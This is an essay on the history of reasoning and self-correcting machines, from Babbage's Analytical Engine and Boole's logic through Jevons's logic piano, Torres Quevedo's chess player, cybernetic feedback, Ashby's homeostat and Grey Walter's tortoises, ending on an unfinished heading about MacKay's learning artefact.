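In the 1790s the French government commissioned Gaspard de Prony to produce enormous new tables of logarithms and trigonometrical quantities. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1842), describes how Prony divided the work. One group of people chose the formulae, and a second calculated values at intervals. A third group of about eighty filled in the gaps by adding and subtracting. Most of them knew no other arithmetic, but they could produce correct logarithms without knowing what a logarithm is.

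Babbage designed his first machine, the Difference Engine, to do the work of those eighty people. The differences between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, for example, are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. You can find the square after 9 by adding 2 to the previous difference, 5, to get 7, and then adding 7 to 9 to get 16. Continuing the series indefinitely takes only addition, which a row of wheels can do. Part of the Difference Engine worked well, but it could only repeat one pattern of additions.

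Menabrea divided mathematics into a mechanical branch, which follows fixed rules, and a branch that needs reasoning. He assigned the first to machines and reserved the second for "pure intellect". The boundary between them could move, because whether a piece of mathematics follows fixed rules partly depends on whether anybody has found the rules yet, and people kept finding more.

### The Analytical Engine

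Babbage began drawing a far more general machine, the Analytical Engine, in about 1834, and never finished it. Its store was to hold numbers on columns of discs, each disc with the ten digits round its edge, so that one column could show one long number. A separate part, the mill, would do the arithmetic. To add two numbers, the Engine would move them from the store to the mill, add them and put the result on another column.

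Punched cards would control the machine, as they already controlled the Jacquard loom, which wove patterned silk. Some cards would set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide, and others would select the columns. An operator could change the calculation by changing the cards, without altering the wheels, much as an operator could reset the pegs of the Jaquet-Droz writing boy.

Unlike the writing boy's pegs, the Engine's cards did not fix every step in advance. Menabrea explains how it would multiply one number by a power of another. To work out 5 × 2³, the Engine first sets a counter to 2, one less than the exponent. The mill multiplies 2 by 2 to get 4, and the counter drops to 1. The mill multiplies by 2 again to get 8, and the counter drops to 0. The zero ends the repetition, and the Engine then multiplies 8 by 5. A single multiplication card works for every power, because the number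 of repetitions depends on a number in the store.

Unlike a figure driven by a pinned barrel, the Engine could also vary its next operation according to the result it had just calculated. In another of Menabrea's examples, the mill subtracts one exponent from another to check whether two terms of an algebraic expression can be combined. If the difference is zero, the mill brings in further cards that add the two terms; otherwise, it does not use those cards.

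Menabrea seems not to have seen how much this mattered. He wrote that the Engine must exclude all trial and guesswork, since it was "not a thinking being" but an automaton that followed the laws imposed on it. Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who translated his memoir, corrected him in a footnote, saying that the Engine could "feel about" to discover which of several things had happened and then choose its course accordingly. "Feel about" is a mental phrase, but her point holds without it, because the Engine subtracts and the answer determines which card comes next.

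Turing thought Babbage had "all the essential ideas" of the digital computer. He estimated that Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been faster than a person but about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer, which was itself slow for 1950. He also argued that electricity can't be the important thing computers and nervous systems share, because Babbage's entirely mechanical design could in principle do the same work as an electrical computer. He called the common emphasis on electricity a superstition.

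### Boole's algebra of classes

In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace suggested that the Engine might work on things other than numbers if people could express the relations between those things in a suitable notation. For example, if the relations between notes in harmony could be written that way, the Engine might compose elaborate pieces of music of any length.

Four years later Boole, a largely self-taught mathematician, showed that logic could be written in this way, though he was not thinking of Babbage's machine. In his algebra a letter stands for a class of things. If x is the class of white things and y is the class of sheep, then xy is the class of white sheep. The class of things that are white and also white is the class of white things, so xx = x. Among ordinary numbers, only 0 and 1 obey that rule. Boole used 1 for the class of everything and 0 for the class of nothing,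 which makes 1 − x the class of everything that is not white.

In this notation, "all A are B" becomes A = AB, because the things that are A are the same as the things that are both A and B. "All B are C" becomes B = BC. Replacing B with BC in the first equation gives A = ABC. Since AB is the same as A, this shortens to A = AC, or "all A are C". Someone could do this without knowing what the letters stood for, just as Prony's eighty workers could do their sums.

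The American engineer Claude Shannon later made the algebra directly useful to computer builders. Barrett and Connell explain in *Jevons and the Logic ‘Piano’* that he showed in his master's thesis that the algebra also describes circuits of electrical switches.

### Jevons's logic machine

William Stanley Jevons, better known as an economist, considered Boole's work the most important in logic for centuries, but found its mathematics needlessly complicated. He preferred to reason by elimination, and he liked the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's story of a hunting dog that comes to a fork with three paths. If the dog sniffs at the first path and then the second and finds no scent on either, it runs down the third without sniffing.

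Jevons's method was to list every possible combination of properties and cross out those that the premises forbid. A capital letter means that a thing has the property and a small letter means that it does not. For three properties there are eight combinations:

| Combination | Premise that rules it out |
|---|---|
| ABC | none |
| ABc | all B are C |
| AbC | all A are B |
| Abc | all A are B |
| aBC | none |
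| aBc | all B are C |
| abC | none |
| abc | none |

Suppose A stands for being a sparrow, B for being a bird and C for having feathers. "All sparrows are birds" rules out the two combinations with A but not B, and "all birds have feathers" rules out the two with B but not C. Four of the eight possible combinations remain. Only one of them contains A, and it also contains C, so all sparrows have feathers.

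The list comes directly from Boole. *Modern Logic* describes it as an expansion of 1, which here means everything. Everything is either A or a, either B or b, and either C or c, and multiplying out (A + a)(B + b)(C + c) gives the eight combinations. Crossing out a combination means that it equals 0.

In 1869 a clockmaker in Salford built a machine for Jevons that eliminated logically inconsistent combinations, and Jevons showed it at the Royal Society in 1870. It looked like a small upright piano with twenty-one keys, most of them for letters and the rest for "is", "or" and punctuation. The operator entered each premise on the keys, and rods then removed the inconsistent combinations from the face of the instrument, according to a description quoted in the Science Bookstore's *Jevons logical machine 1870* (2019). In his paper on the machine, Jevons referred to Babbage and wrote that the mind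 seemed able to create "its own rival in the wheels and levers of an insensible machine" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath*, 2026).

The American philosopher Charles Peirce complained in *Logical Machines* (1887) that the logic piano only displays the combinations that remain and leaves the user to find the conclusion. The user has to notice that C is present wherever A is, which Peirce thought harder than drawing the conclusion without the machine. He preferred a newer design by Allan Marquand of Princeton, which arranged the combinations more clearly and needed far fewer movements to work a syllogism, though it too left the user to pick out the result.

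The piano could also handle only four terms, which have sixteen combinations. Barrett and Connell report that Jevons had wanted a machine for sixteen terms but gave up because it would have filled a wall of his office. Sixteen terms have 65,536 combinations, and each further term doubles the number. Descartes saw this difficulty in any machine that needs a separate part for every case. Boole's substitution avoids it, at least for a simple syllogism, because A = AB = ABC = AC takes the same few steps however many other terms the problem contains.

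Peirce explained how a machine can reach a conclusion that nobody put into it. If its parts are connected so that whenever event A happens, event B must happen too, and B is connected to event C in the same way, then A will bring about C, although nobody connected those two directly. He thought that in this sense every machine is a reasoning machine, even a chemist's retort. But he did not always use the word "reasoning" so broadly. In an undated manuscript, *Reasoning and Instinct*, he denied that logical machines strictly reason, because they cannot criticise themselves or correct defects that arise in their own working.

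### Torres Quevedo's chess player

In 1912 Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that, unlike the logic piano, had to respond to an opponent, and he exhibited it in Paris in 1914. It played a chess endgame with a king and a rook against a human who had only a king. The pieces had metal bases that closed electrical circuits, so the machine registered which square each one stood on. After the opponent moved, it worked out a reply and moved its own piece. If the opponent made an illegal move, a lamp lit up, and after three illegal moves the machine stopped playing.

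The machine's king and rook started near the top of the board and drove the opposing king down to the bottom row. A few rules determined every move:

1. If the opposing king is on the same side of the board as the rook, within the same three outer columns, move the rook to the far side.
2. Otherwise, if the rook is more than one row above the opposing king, move the rook down a row.
3. If the rook is exactly one row above it, and the two kings are more than two rows apart, move the machine's own king down a row.
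4. If the kings are two rows apart, count how many columns separate them. If the number is odd, move the rook one square sideways. If it is even, move the machine's king one column closer. If it is zero, move the rook down a row and give check.

Suppose the opposing king is in the middle of the bottom row and the machine's king faces it with one empty square between them. The rook is on the row between the kings, at the far right. The fourth rule applies, and no columns separate the kings, so the rook moves down to the bottom row. This is checkmate because the rook attacks along the bottom row and the machine's king guards all three squares the opposing king could move up to.

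The machine often took more moves than it needed, but it always won from its usual starting position. In this ending, each of its moves followed necessarily from the position, although Poe had thought that only a mind could choose a chess move. Three different pieces can stand on a chessboard in 249,984 ways. Many of these positions are illegal or could not arise in the machine's games, and Torres Quevedo could handle the rest by measuring a few distances instead of building a separate arrangement for each.

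In his *Essays on Automatics* (1914), Torres Quevedo took up Descartes's claim that no machine could pass the language test. He thought Descartes had wrongly supposed that the automaton itself would have to do the reasoning, when its builder does it beforehand. He argued that a builder can always make an automaton whose every act depends on a given set of circumstances, following whatever rules the builder chooses. Each circumstance moves a switch, the switches together complete a particular circuit, and that circuit sets off the act.

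This claim seems right in principle, but Descartes's practical objection remains, since nobody could build a separate circuit for every occasion in life. Torres Quevedo's chess player did not need a separate circuit for every position because he had found rules that use very little information about the position, but nobody in 1914 had comparable rules for conversation.

### Whether a machine can originate anything

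If the builder does the reasoning beforehand, the machine may not contribute anything of its own. Lovelace had raised this doubt in 1843, while warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do. In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths.

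Lovelace insisted that the Engine could solve problems nobody had worked through before, so long as people knew which operations to order. She even suggested that people might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily and set the Engine to work on them, getting results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she regarded this as little more than a philosophical amusement. People still had to supply the method and decide what was worth calculating.

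Peirce named two "inherent impotencies" of every machine. The first is that it has no initiative. It cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. He gave the example of a geometry theorem that follows from a few premises by seventy or eighty very simple steps, and asked how a machine could find its way through such a labyrinth. He did not consider this a defect, because people want a machine to do their business and not its own. They no more want an original machine, he wrote, than a housebuilder wants an original journeyman or the trustees of an American college would hire an original professor.

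The second impotency Peirce found in machines is that a machine can do only what its designer made it for, up to a fixed limit. The logic machines of his day could handle only a few letters, while a mind "working with a pencil and plenty of paper" has no such limit. But the comparison is uneven, because he allowed paper only to the mind. In Turing's account of the computer, the store serves as the paper. An engineer can enlarge the store, though it remains finite, as does any actual supply of paper.

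Peirce's claim about choosing between procedures was already doubtful in 1887, since the Analytical Engine could switch from one to another when a result called for it. Finding a path through a long proof is much harder, because at each stage many steps are permissible and few are useful. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon ran a program called the Logic Theorist that did this for theorems in logic, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. Peirce had allowed for such a success, and said that the machine would still do only the special kind of thing its designer had planned. (He also noticed that reasoning about relations is far harder to mechanise than syllogisms, which Amini (2008), in *Logical machines*, reads as a premonition of later theorems about the formal limits of computation.)

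Hartree quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949 and thought it still true of the computers he knew. A computer's next step can depend on an earlier result, but the people who write its instructions have to decide beforehand which results matter and what should follow from each. Mays considered the reply that another machine might write the instructions. He said that somebody would then have to instruct that machine, and so on until the series reached a human being.

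Mays was right about the computers of 1952, but his regress shows only that a person started the process. Parents and teachers start a child's education, yet we still credit the adult with some of their own ideas. Turing made a similar point in 1950 against the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He wrote that nobody can be certain their own original work is not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles.

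Hartree had left open whether engineers could build equipment that would "think for itself" and called the question stimulating and exciting. Turing did not contradict him, but argued that Lovelace had lacked the evidence to settle it. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other machine that works in distinct steps. So if any such machine can think for itself, Babbage's could have done so too with suitable cards, though the argument does not show that any can.

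Turing then considered a version of the objection that he thought was better, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected a critic to say that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine, and replied that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us.

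The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* criticises Turing for replacing the question of whether machines can originate anything with the question of whether they can surprise us. The criticism is fair, since a slate that falls off a roof can surprise you without originating anything. But Turing's last point in this passage does not depend on surprise. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that when a mind learns a fact, it immediately knows all the consequences. If this were true, there would be no value in working out the consequences, by machine or otherwise.

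A machine that follows its instructions exactly can still be hard to predict. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried. The computer did exactly what he had ordered, but Turing himself would have had to do the calculation to know the answer in advance.

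A machine can therefore reach conclusions its maker doesn't know, and the critics in MacKay's lecture were wrong if they meant to deny this. Their claim was more defensible if they meant that no existing machine set its own problems. Turing also replied to Lovelace that a machine might learn, and so come to do things nobody had ordered it to do.

### MacKay's yes-or-no code

MacKay brought this work together in a short passage on how an artefact could handle abstract ideas. He described giving every fact a binary code number, in which each digit answers one question from a standard list, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, as in twenty questions. Deduction from the facts then amounts to binary arithmetic on their numbers, which any computer can do.

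Jevons's syllogism can serve as an example, since MacKay did not work through one. Let the eight questions be whether each combination in the table can exist, in order from ABC to abc. "All A are B" rules out the third and fourth combinations, so its code has 0 in those places and 1 everywhere else.

| Statement | Code |
|---|---|
| All A are B | 11001111 |
| All B are C | 10111011 |
| Both together | 10001011 |
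| All A are C | 10101111 |

Multiplying the codes for the two premises digit by digit combines them, leaving a 1 only where both have a 1. The third line of the table shows the result. Multiplying that result by the code for "all A are C" tests whether this conclusion follows. The answer is 10001011 again, which means the conclusion rules out nothing that the premises had not already ruled out, and therefore follows from them. A machine can do this check too, so it can test a conclusion that the logic piano would have left the user to notice.

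MacKay thought computers could in this way mechanise reasoning "as complex as desired". With twenty yes-or-no questions, a code can distinguish more than a million facts, and each further question doubles the number. An artefact that used such a code could even hold a conversation on a suitable subject, such as chess.

Mays added that the code is ideal only for "exact information of limited variety". It can record whether a chess piece is on a square, but not whether a friend's joke was slightly unkind, because that question has no yes or no answer. Somebody also has to choose the questions in advance, and two things that differ only in ways the questions do not cover will get the same number. Mays thought this made Boole's algebra hopeless as a universal language. Much of what people say is meant to express feeling rather than state facts, and he remarked that verse written in truth-values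 would not even be dull prose, "but just bad logic".

MacKay saw another limitation, which more questions would not remove. However flexibly an artefact of this kind responded, two identical copies that received identical information would always do the same thing. People commonly suppose that this is not true of human beings, and MacKay did not think it had to be true of every artefact.

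## Machines that correct their own course towards a goal

MacKay thought two developments, Boole's logic and the self-adjusting control, had changed the prospects for an artificial man. A self-adjusting control brings a machine back to a set level when something pushes it away. MacKay's critics had complained that an artefact could not modify its responses, but doing so is the main function of such a control. By the 1940s some scientists were arguing that machines of this kind have purposes.

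### Measure, compare, act

MacKay used the thermostat as an example. Suppose you set one to 20 degrees. As the room cools, a metal strip inside it bends, and just below 20 degrees the strip closes a switch that turns on the heater. The room warms up, the strip straightens, and the heater goes off. The device measures the temperature, compares it with the set level and acts on the difference. If you open a window, the heater stays on longer, although the thermostat detects only the temperature.

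Engineers call this negative feedback. The device measures the effect of its action, then acts to reduce any remaining error. Vaucanson's flute player had no such feedback because it could not detect its own wrong notes.

James Watt's governor of 1788 controlled the speed of a steam engine, which otherwise rose with the boiler pressure and fell with the load. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter from a book by Gary Cziko, explains how it worked. The engine turned an upright shaft with a heavy metal ball hanging on each side. If the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. If it slowed down, the balls dropped and the valve opened wider. (Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, has the valve opening when the engine runs too fast, which would make it run faster still.)

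The weight of the governor's balls and the lengths of its rods determine the speed it maintains, so an engineer who wants a different speed has to adjust them. No part of the governor stores that speed as a number. Under a heavy load, the engine settles a little below its usual speed, because the valve has to stay further open and can do so only while the balls hang lower.

Self-adjusting controls are far older than MacKay implied when he treated them as a nineteenth-century development. In the third century BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria kept the water in his clock at a constant level by much the same means as the float and valve in a modern lavatory cistern. In 1624, thirteen years before Descartes published his two tests, the French scholar Peiresc wrote about the furnaces of the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel, one of which would hold its fire at any desired heat. Self-correcting machines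 therefore existed before most of the arguments that treated machines as passive, but they seem to have had little influence on those arguments.

Negative feedback can also compensate for faults in the device itself. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, wanted telephone amplifiers that could work on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years while their valves wore out. In 1927 he realised he could build an amplifier much stronger than necessary and feed part of its output back to oppose the input. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by A, and a fraction β of the output is fed back, the overall amplification is A / (1 + Aβ). With A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, the overall amplification is 99.9, and it falls only to 99.8 if ageing valves halve A.

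### How a correction can make things worse

Whether negative feedback works depends on the fraction of the error, k, that a device removes at each step. The new error is (1 − k) times the old one, so after n steps it is (1 − k)ⁿ times the original error. The table below starts with an error of 10, and a minus sign means the device has overshot the goal.

| k | Error after one, two and three steps | What happens |
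|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | the error shrinks steadily |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | the error disappears at once |
| 1.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 | the device overshoots but settles |
| 2 | −10, 10, −10 | the device swings for ever |
| 2.5 | −15, 22.5, −33.75 | the swings grow |
| −0.5 | 15, 22.5, 33.75 | the error grows without swinging |

The error shrinks to zero only if k is between 0 and 2. With k = 2.5, the device pushes in the right direction, but so hard that it ends up further from the goal on the other side. With k = −0.5, it pushes in the wrong direction, which is positive feedback. Positive feedback also makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker.

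Acting on old information can make a device overshoot, just as correcting too strongly can. A device with k = 1 removes the whole error in one step if its measurement is up to date. If the measurement is always one step old, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on for ever, because each correction is based on the previous error instead of the current one. People do the same with a shower that responds slowly, turning the tap too far towards hot and then too far towards cold.

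Some delay is unavoidable in feedback. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch noted that every feedback system is a closed path with a natural period. He added that the information going round the path matters, not the energy. On this view, a nervous system and a steam engine could have the same problem with delay.

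### The classification of 1943

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device had to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the actual state and an intended one.

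Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, whatever the object is made of. The scheme amounts to four yes-or-no questions, each applied only if the answer to the one before was yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
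|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | active | passive, like a thrown stone |
| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | purposeful | purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour on the way? | feedback, or "teleological" | non-feedback, like a frog striking at a fly |
| Does it allow for where the goal is going to be? | predictive, like a cat heading off a mouse | non-predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

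Rosenblueth and his colleagues ranked predictions by how many paths an animal or machine has to foresee. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the stone's path too, and shooting with a bow takes a still higher order of prediction. They suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly because they can manage higher orders, which would make this difference one of degree.

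"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. It rejects the common view that all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed to tell the time, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. If it is ten minutes slow, it stays ten minutes slow. A gun has no goal of its own either, since its owner can fire it at random, and a roulette wheel is designed to have none.

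A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism turns when its target ship turns, because its course depends on where the ship is. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful". Unlike purpose in the argument from design, this kind depends on how the machine behaves, and a maker's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The 1943 paper's scheme is inconsistent about feedback. It includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, but the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. A frog striking at a fly belongs to this class, and it at least sees the fly before it strikes. But the class also includes a machine set to hit a lamp even though it cannot detect light, and it is hard to see how this machine differs from an aimed gun.

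The word "teleological" had a bad reputation among scientists. A teleological explanation accounts for something by the end it serves, and this had seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. Feedback removes the difficulty, because the heater comes on in response to the cold room now, not the warmth an hour later. Rosenblueth and his colleagues therefore kept the word, but only for behaviour that depends on the remaining difference between the current state and the goal. In this sense a thermostat can be teleological even if physical causes determine everything it does.

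They believed that human action works similarly. When you lift a glass of water to drink, you choose the goal, and the movements follow automatically. You do not order particular muscles to contract by particular amounts.

Their best evidence came from patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A machine that steers towards a moving light swings in the same way if it overcorrects, as the device with k = 2.5 does. Rosenblueth and his colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

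Two systems can fail in similar ways for different reasons, so the comparison was only a suggestion, but physiologists could investigate it. Even if it is right, it shows that people use feedback when they act on purpose, not that everything with feedback has purposes as people do.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues found no difference in kind between the behaviour of machines and that of living things, but large differences in their construction. A television receiver, they wrote, has in effect a single light-sensitive cell that works about 20 million times a second, while a human eye has more than 120 million cells working side by side. They thought a robot animal built with the methods of 1943 might be faster and stronger than the living animal, but would have only a rudimentary memory and ability to learn.

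### The dispute with Richard Taylor

The American philosopher Richard Taylor examined these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), beginning with "behaviour", which the 1943 paper defined as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. He noted that, by this definition, a still object behaves if other things move around it, so a lamp post behaves when a bus goes past. He was right, but the point does little to weaken the 1943 paper, which already described the term as too broad until further divisions narrowed it. The first division excludes the lamp post because a lamp post supplies no energy.

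Taylor's doubts about goals were more serious. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had not defined "correlation", so Taylor took it to mean any mutual relation between two things. But almost everything that moves ends up in some definite relation to something else. If a car sets off with nobody at the wheel and stops against a wall, it has reached a definite position relative to the wall, but nobody would call the wall its goal. Taylor thought it difficult to identify the goal of any inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

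Feedback offers a partial answer. We can test whether the wall is the car's goal by moving the wall and seeing whether the car follows. The driverless car fails this test, but the target-seeking torpedo passes it. However, a torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship's propeller will follow a noisy decoy just as well. If we say that its goal is to sink a ship, we are describing the navy's purpose, as Taylor feared. If we say that its goal is to reach the noise, we can check this by experiment without asking the navy, but this is not what anybody wanted the torpedo for.

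Taylor also objected to the statement that a system may reach a final condition. The definition does need repair here, because Watt's governor holds the speed near a set level for as long as the engine runs and never reaches a final condition. If we replace "final condition" with "set state", the definition covers the governor and still excludes the clock, which never measures its own error.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it.

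Whether the car has a driver might make no difference to someone watching from the pavement. The car turns when the man turns, and one description of the pursuit covers both cases. This is useful for anyone who wants a single science of behaviour for machines and animals. But a court would want to know whether anyone was driving, because it would need to know who meant to kill the man. The example shows that a machine can behave as if it had a purpose, and Taylor could accept this without accepting that the machine has one.

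Rosenblueth and Wiener also criticised Taylor for not explaining what he meant by purpose. In a rejoinder, he admitted the omission but denied that it weakened his case. He was right, since you can show that a definition is wrong without having a better one. He also gave his own account, in which an agent acts on purpose if it desires something and believes that its behaviour will help to bring it about. He added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to discover its purpose. You know you are going to the kitchen for a glass of water before you set off, but anyone else has to watch you or ask.

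This is a strong objection to the view that a purpose is only a pattern of outward behaviour, but it less clearly excludes machines. Taylor allowed that a belief can be tacit. He said that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Presumably we credit the man with this belief because he sat down. Someone could credit a machine with a tacit belief on the same kind of evidence, and Taylor would need a further reason to disagree.

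Wimsatt notes in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that Taylor and later critics mainly attacked the assumption that one can define purpose while treating the object as a "black box", without looking inside. Their objections did not cast doubt on feedback as an explanation of how such machines work. The proposal was also less original than many people in the 1940s thought. Taylor pointed out that the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed practically the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam governor among his examples.

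### The electric dog

By 1950 inventors had been building light-following machines for decades. In about 1912 the Americans John Hays Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner made an "electric dog", a box on wheels that followed a person carrying a lamp. It had two selenium cells for eyes, with a partition between them. Selenium conducts electricity better in the light, so when the lamp moved to the left, more current flowed through the left cell. This made the dog turn left until both cells received equal light.

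The biologist Jacques Loeb cited the machine in support of his theory that insects and other simple animals move towards light in much the same way. Miessner predicted in 1916 that the dog might become a fearless weapon that would hunt and kill at the will of its master.

Later robot dogs were mostly for entertainment. According to Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, a French "Philidog" at a Paris radio exhibition in 1929 followed an electric torch and barked if the torch came too near its nose. She also quotes a story about a dog meant to attack visitors at the 1939 New York World's Fair and bite their calves. Shortly before the fair opened, it rushed through an open door towards the lights of a passing car and was run over, because it was attracted to anything that set off its sensor, not only to people.

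### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) tried to explain how a nervous system could be a mechanism and still adapt. One of his examples was a student using a microscope for the first time. If the object appears too far to the right, the student has to push the slide further to the right to bring it to the centre. This is the reverse of what happens everywhere else, so the skill cannot be inborn. The student is clumsy at first but can do it after a few days.

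The microscope has changed the sign of k in the rule for errors. A thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a hot room until somebody switched it off, but the student changes his own response. Ashby wanted a machine that could do the same.

According to Asaro, Ashby built his homeostat in 1947. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. Each magnet's position controlled the current that its unit sent to the others, and those currents moved the other magnets. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 positions, which changed how the unit responded to the currents. Ashby had chosen the settings for these positions from a table of random numbers. The switches kept moving until they happened to reach a combination that kept all four magnets near the centre.

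Suppose a simplified version of the machine has only one error to correct, and its switch moves to a new value of k whenever that error goes beyond 20 in either direction. The machine starts wired backwards, with k = −0.5, so an error of 10 grows to 15 and then to 22.5, and the switch moves. The next setting happens to be k = 2.5, which sends the error to −33.75, and the switch moves again, this time to k = 0.5. The error then shrinks to −16.9, −8.4 and −4.2, and the switch stays where it is.

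Ashby called this property "ultrastability". One feedback loop corrects the error, and a second changes the first when it isn't working. He compared the process to natural selection, because unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones remain. He hoped to show that the principle could make a machine's behaviour "as adaptive as we please" and might even explain human adaptation.

Random search can be very slow. Four switches with 25 positions each have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ten switches would have almost 10¹⁴, and a machine that tried one combination a second would need about three million years to try them all. Ashby recognised that the principle was not enough on its own for large systems. He argued that many parts of a brain must remain constant for much of the time, which would let the brain adapt one part at a time.

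### Grey Walter's tortoises

Grey Walter wanted to produce apparently complex behaviour with as few parts as possible. He made his tortoises from war-surplus components and pieces of old alarm clocks. Each had two valves and two motors, one to drive it and one to steer, and a light-sensitive cell that turned with the steering. Boden gives the rules that governed the motors:

- In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the tortoise wandered about while its cell scanned the room.
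- In moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the tortoise drove towards the light at full speed.
- In strong light, the steering motor came on again at half speed, so the tortoise turned away.

If the shell touched an obstacle, the tortoise backed off. When its batteries ran low, it headed for a bright light over its hutch, recharged through contacts there, and went wandering again.

These few rules produced behaviour that people found remarkably lifelike. Each tortoise carried a small lamp, so it approached its own reflection in a mirror, backed away when it touched the glass, and then approached again. Two tortoises behaved the same way with each other. At a scientific meeting, a tortoise seemed fascinated by women's legs, apparently because nylon stockings reflected the light.

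If a tortoise stood between two equally attractive lights, it went to one of them instead of getting stuck, because its turning photocell faced one light before the other and the tortoise drove towards that light. Grey Walter described this as avoiding a dilemma, and also associated it with free will, though only in the sense of unpredictability.

Grey Walter also built a circuit called CORA that imitated Pavlov's experiments on conditioning in dogs. If a whistle blew repeatedly just before a flash of light, a tortoise connected to CORA learned to come when it heard the whistle alone. Descartes had expected a dog whipped while a violin played to learn to fear the music in much the same way, so he would probably not have been surprised that a machine could do this.

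### Pursuing a goal and choosing one

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) used the torpedo as its example of intrinsic purpose, but a torpedo is about as servile, in MacKay's sense, as a machine can be, since it is destroyed in carrying out a navy's orders. Feedback changes only how a machine carries out other people's purposes, and it gives the torpedo no way to call off the attack. Vaucanson had to settle every movement of his flute player's fingers in advance, while the designer of a torpedo only has to settle the goal and can let the route depend on the target ship's movements.

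The goals of the other machines came from people too. A householder sets the thermostat, and an engineer adjusts the rods of the governor. Ashby decided that his homeostat should keep its magnets near the centre, though it found its own way of doing so. Grey Walter built the tortoise to avoid a bright light when its batteries were full and to approach one when they were low, so he had also set the condition under which it appeared to change its goal.

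Early writers on feedback paid little attention to where goals come from. Cziko's *The Things We Do* notes that "purpose" is prominent in the title of the 1943 paper but almost absent from the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), where it appears only in "purpose tremor", a medical condition.

One device can set the goal of another, as when a timer turns a thermostat down at night, though somebody has to set the timer. Living bodies also change their set levels. A fever raises the temperature that the body maintains, so a patient may shiver at 38 degrees. Nobody chooses to have a fever, to have a normal temperature of about 37 degrees or to get hungry. Since human beings have many goals that they did not choose, a machine isn't servile merely because its first goals came from somewhere else. But a hungry person can decide to fast, perhaps for religious or political reasons. The governor,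 the homeostat and the tortoise could not do anything comparable, but MacKay thought that a suitably designed artefact could.

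## MacKay's design for an artefact that learns and forms purposes

An artefact that reasons with MacKay's yes-or-no codes always acts as an identical copy with the same information would. MacKay treated this as a simple test of whether an artefact is deterministic. He then described another kind of artefact, whose copies would not always act alike.

The test shows whether a machine's choices are random or only look random, which nobody can tell by watching a single machine. Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a machine can imitate chance by basing its choices on the digits of π, which look random but never change. Two copies of this machine that start at the same digit will always make the same choices, but two copies that use clicks from a piece of radium will soon make different ones.

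People are harder to test, because no two are identical and even twins never receive identical information. MacKay noted that the physiology of his day offered little support for the idea that anyone could predict a brain's activity for long, even in principle. But a brain that nobody could predict in practice might still be deterministic, as Turing's sixteen-figure program was, because a second copy would have given the same replies.

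One way to escape determinism is to add chance to a machine that otherwise follows rules. Turing described a computer with an instruction to throw a die and store the result. People sometimes said that such a machine had free will, though Turing would not use the phrase himself. MacKay proposed the reverse, starting with an artefact that acts more or less at random and gradually giving it coordination and purpose.

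### A typewriter with 5,000 keys

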